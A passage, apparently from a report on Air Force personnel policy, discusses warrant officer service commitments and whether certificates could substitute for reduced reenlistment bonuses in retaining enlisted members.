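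Retention among warrant officers can't be judged quickly. Those on active duty owe five years from the day they graduate from the initial school, so the first graduates can't leave before December 2029, two years after the program's current funding runs out. Promotion to any of the top three grades adds a two-year commitment.

Enlisted members might respond differently, if RAND's idea reaches them. The number of Air Force career fields eligible for reenlistment bonuses fell by 73 percent in fiscal year 2026, according to *Air Force slashes number of fields eligible for fiscal year 2026 reenlistment bonuses* (Stassis, 2026). If the Air Force made the cut because enough people are staying anyway, losing a few certificate holders would do less harm. If it did so because money is short, a certificate is a poor substitute for a bonus, particularly for someone whose new skills would earn more outside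 the Air Force.
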